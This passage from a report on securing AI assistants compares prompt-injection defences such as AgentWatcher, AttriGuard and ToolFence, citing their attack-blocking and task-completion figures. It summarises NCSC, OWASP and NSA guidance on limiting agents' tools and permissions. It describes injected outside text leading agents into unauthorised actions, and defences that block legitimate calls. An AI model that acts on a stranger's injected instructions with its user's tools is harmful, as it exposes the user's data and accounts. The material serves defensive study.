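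One guard, AgentWatcher, reduced attack success from 16% to zero in a test with 200 inputs, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%. Another, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones in the matched cases. The difference could be chance, but there was clearly no evidence that AttriGuard could tell the two kinds of call apart. In Li, Cao and Xiao's AgentDojo tests, it had stopped every attack while reducing the share of tasks completed by about five percentage points, so that result alone would have given developers little warning of how it performed in the matched cases.

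An assistant can still complete the user's task after one of its calls is blocked. Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks containing text that conflicted with the user's request. It reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%, with no clear loss of authorised outcomes. The assistant went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of 13 blocked attacks, but the user did not get the authorised result in any of the nine cases where AttriGuard blocked a legitimate action.

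Benchmarks can also exaggerate how much a defence limits an assistant's work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill. An assistant could not complete those tasks with any defence, so comparisons of completed work are fairer on tasks without an attack.

### What official and standards bodies advise

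David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre assumes the worst case, in which a successful attacker can use every tool the assistant has. Each tool can then be tested by asking whether the owner would let a stranger use it. If not, the assistant should not have that tool while it reads strangers' text, or ordinary software should restrict what the tool can do.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns against "excessive agency", which means giving an application more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It advises developers to remove unneeded tools, run the remaining ones with the requesting user's permissions, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions.

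The US National Security Agency criticized the security of MCP itself. Companies that accept this criticism cannot rely on compliance with the protocol for protection, and have to add their own controls around the client and each server.

The three are compatible, but they don't offer equal protection. When tools run as the requesting user, an outsider can still reach whatever that user can, as in the furniture company's case. The British test is stricter because it considers who wrote the text. The 2026 evidence gives the least support to OWASP's reliance on human approval, at least for prompts that appear dozens of times a day. Human approval is easier to defend for a handful of serious actions. Anthropic gives similar advice about its own product, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

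### The objection that limits remove the value

People use assistants to avoid doing each step themselves, and every limit can bring some of that work back. An assistant that cannot reach the network may be unable to install a package. One that cannot act on outside instructions may fail at an ordinary website login that requires it to find a code in an email and enter it as the site directs. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. The company also reports that customers' developers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Interruptions are a real problem, but some of that difference may come from the developers themselves, since they chose the mode.

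CaMeL's lost tasks support the objection, and so does ToolFence's poor performance without its reviewer. The full ToolFence system, however, reduced task completion by only one to two percentage points in the three tests above. The reduction was small because the system limited the recipient and the amount while letting the assistant choose its own steps. A limit's effect on task completion seems to depend more on how well it matches the task than on how strict it is.

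Clear limits can even help an assistant do its job. A user who says which files the assistant may delete, for example, also gives it information about the task. In the study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, stating the permitted scope raised the share of tasks that ended in the correct state from 25% to 94% in Claude Code and from 34% to 99% in Codex. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so everyday gains would be smaller.

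Some work will still be lost, because none of these designs can make it safe for an unsupervised assistant with access to private data to carry out whatever a stranger's document requests. Companies can usually divide such a job between the assistant and an employee. The furniture company's agent could look up the one customer who wrote in and send a routine reply by itself, while an employee handles requests to change an account or send records to a new address.
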